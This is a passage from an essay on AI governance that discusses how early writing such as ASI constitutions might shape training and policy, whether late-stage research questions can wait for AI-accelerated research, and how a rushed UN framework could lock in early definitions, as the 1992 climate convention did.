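Early writing could also influence AI systems directly if they train on it. *Time to think about ASI constitutions* suggests that advanced AI systems might use a constitution for superintelligence as a reference if they treat human-written texts about values as relevant or authoritative. This is conjecture. Jedlička expects early decisions about data and training to leave "foundational imprints" on later models, but gives examples of deliberate choices by companies and governments, such as rules that lead Chinese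 models to avoid certain political subjects.

A single essay is likely to have far less effect. If a model trained on 15 trillion words, a 10,000-word essay would make up less than one part in a billion of its training data. That share would grow if many people quoted or repeated the essay.

A company can give a text much more weight by training a model to follow it. *Carving up the future* notes that Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude includes a line about the "welfare of animals and of all sentient beings". But such a text is already company policy, and the company can change it before training the next model.

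### Questions that can wait

Some of MacAskill's colleagues think researchers should postpone many questions about the later stages of AI development. They expect AI to raise the world's capacity for strategic research to 100 times its present level, perhaps in about five years (their range is 18 months to 15 years). They therefore think work done today will add very little to questions that can wait until then. They would postpone most work on how to divide up galaxies, for example, or on laws for living with superintelligent agents. They would still work now on decisions that will come sooner, choices that will be hard to reverse, and better basic concepts.

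A reader objected that this help is uncertain. If there is a 50 percent chance that AI will do more than 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50 percent chance that it will do none, the expected value of working on the question now falls only to about half. The best project on a late-stage topic may well be more than twice as valuable as the best on an early-stage one, so it could still be the better choice. If the chance of help is 90 percent, the value falls to about a tenth.

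We can use the same reasoning to decide how much work each topic should get. Suppose the value of a little more work on a topic is proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the amount already done. If AI will make the early work redundant with probability *q*, the expected value of a little more work is proportional to (1 − *q*)/*x*. Researchers get the most from their time when this expected value is equal for all topics, so *x* should be proportional to 1 − *q*. For example, suppose 30 researchers are split between two equally important topics, and *q* is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Then 20 should work on the first and 10 on the second.

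One defender of postponement accepted this mathematics but thought the chance of help could easily exceed 90 percent for some questions. The objector doubted that, because outside researchers may not have access to the best AI systems, people may need the answers sooner than expected, and AI may become good at engineering before philosophy. At 99 percent, early work keeps only a hundredth of its value, so a fairly small disagreement about the probability makes a large difference.

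How long the conclusions of early work survive depends partly on whether later researchers copy them. Suppose 7 of the first 10 papers on a subject support a certain plan, and AI then helps to produce 1,000 more. If the new papers support each plan in the same proportion as the papers before them, the expected share of papers supporting the plan stays at 70 percent. If the new authors judge the plan for themselves and half of them support it, the share falls to just over 50 percent. A hundredfold increase in research would therefore do little to displace early ideas if the AI systems had learned the subject mainly from the early papers.

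In the meantime, people can easily switch between proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers an alternative to the convention and includes the full text of a draft agreement. Someone who supports MacAskill's plan can switch to this one or support both. In a hurried negotiation, the draft agreement might have an advantage simply because delegates could copy its wording.

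Early proposals should also become easier to displace as the topic gets more attention. At present, few people care who decides when an intelligence explosion has begun. If the answer starts to affect jobs, profits or armies, governments and companies will propose their own plans, and they will have much more power than the people who made the early proposals.

### A framework within a year

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). If they try to meet this deadline, ideas will have much less time to change between a proposal and an official text. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that new treaties can take years to negotiate. To finish in one year, drafters would probably borrow heavily from existing laws,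 company policies and declarations. They would have little reason to take up proposals about distant galaxies, but they might adopt definitions and thresholds without much debate.

A framework agreed quickly can have lasting effects even if it leaves most of the details for later. Governments negotiated the UN climate convention in about 15 months and adopted it in May 1992. An annex listed the industrialised countries, mostly OECD members and former communist states. Only countries on this list accepted binding emissions limits in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. South Korea had joined the OECD the year before, but it was not on the list and had no binding limit. The Paris Agreement largely dropped the division in 2015. A framework on AI could include a similar list, for example of the countries or kinds of model that need the most oversight, before anyone knows which will be the most powerful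 ten years later.
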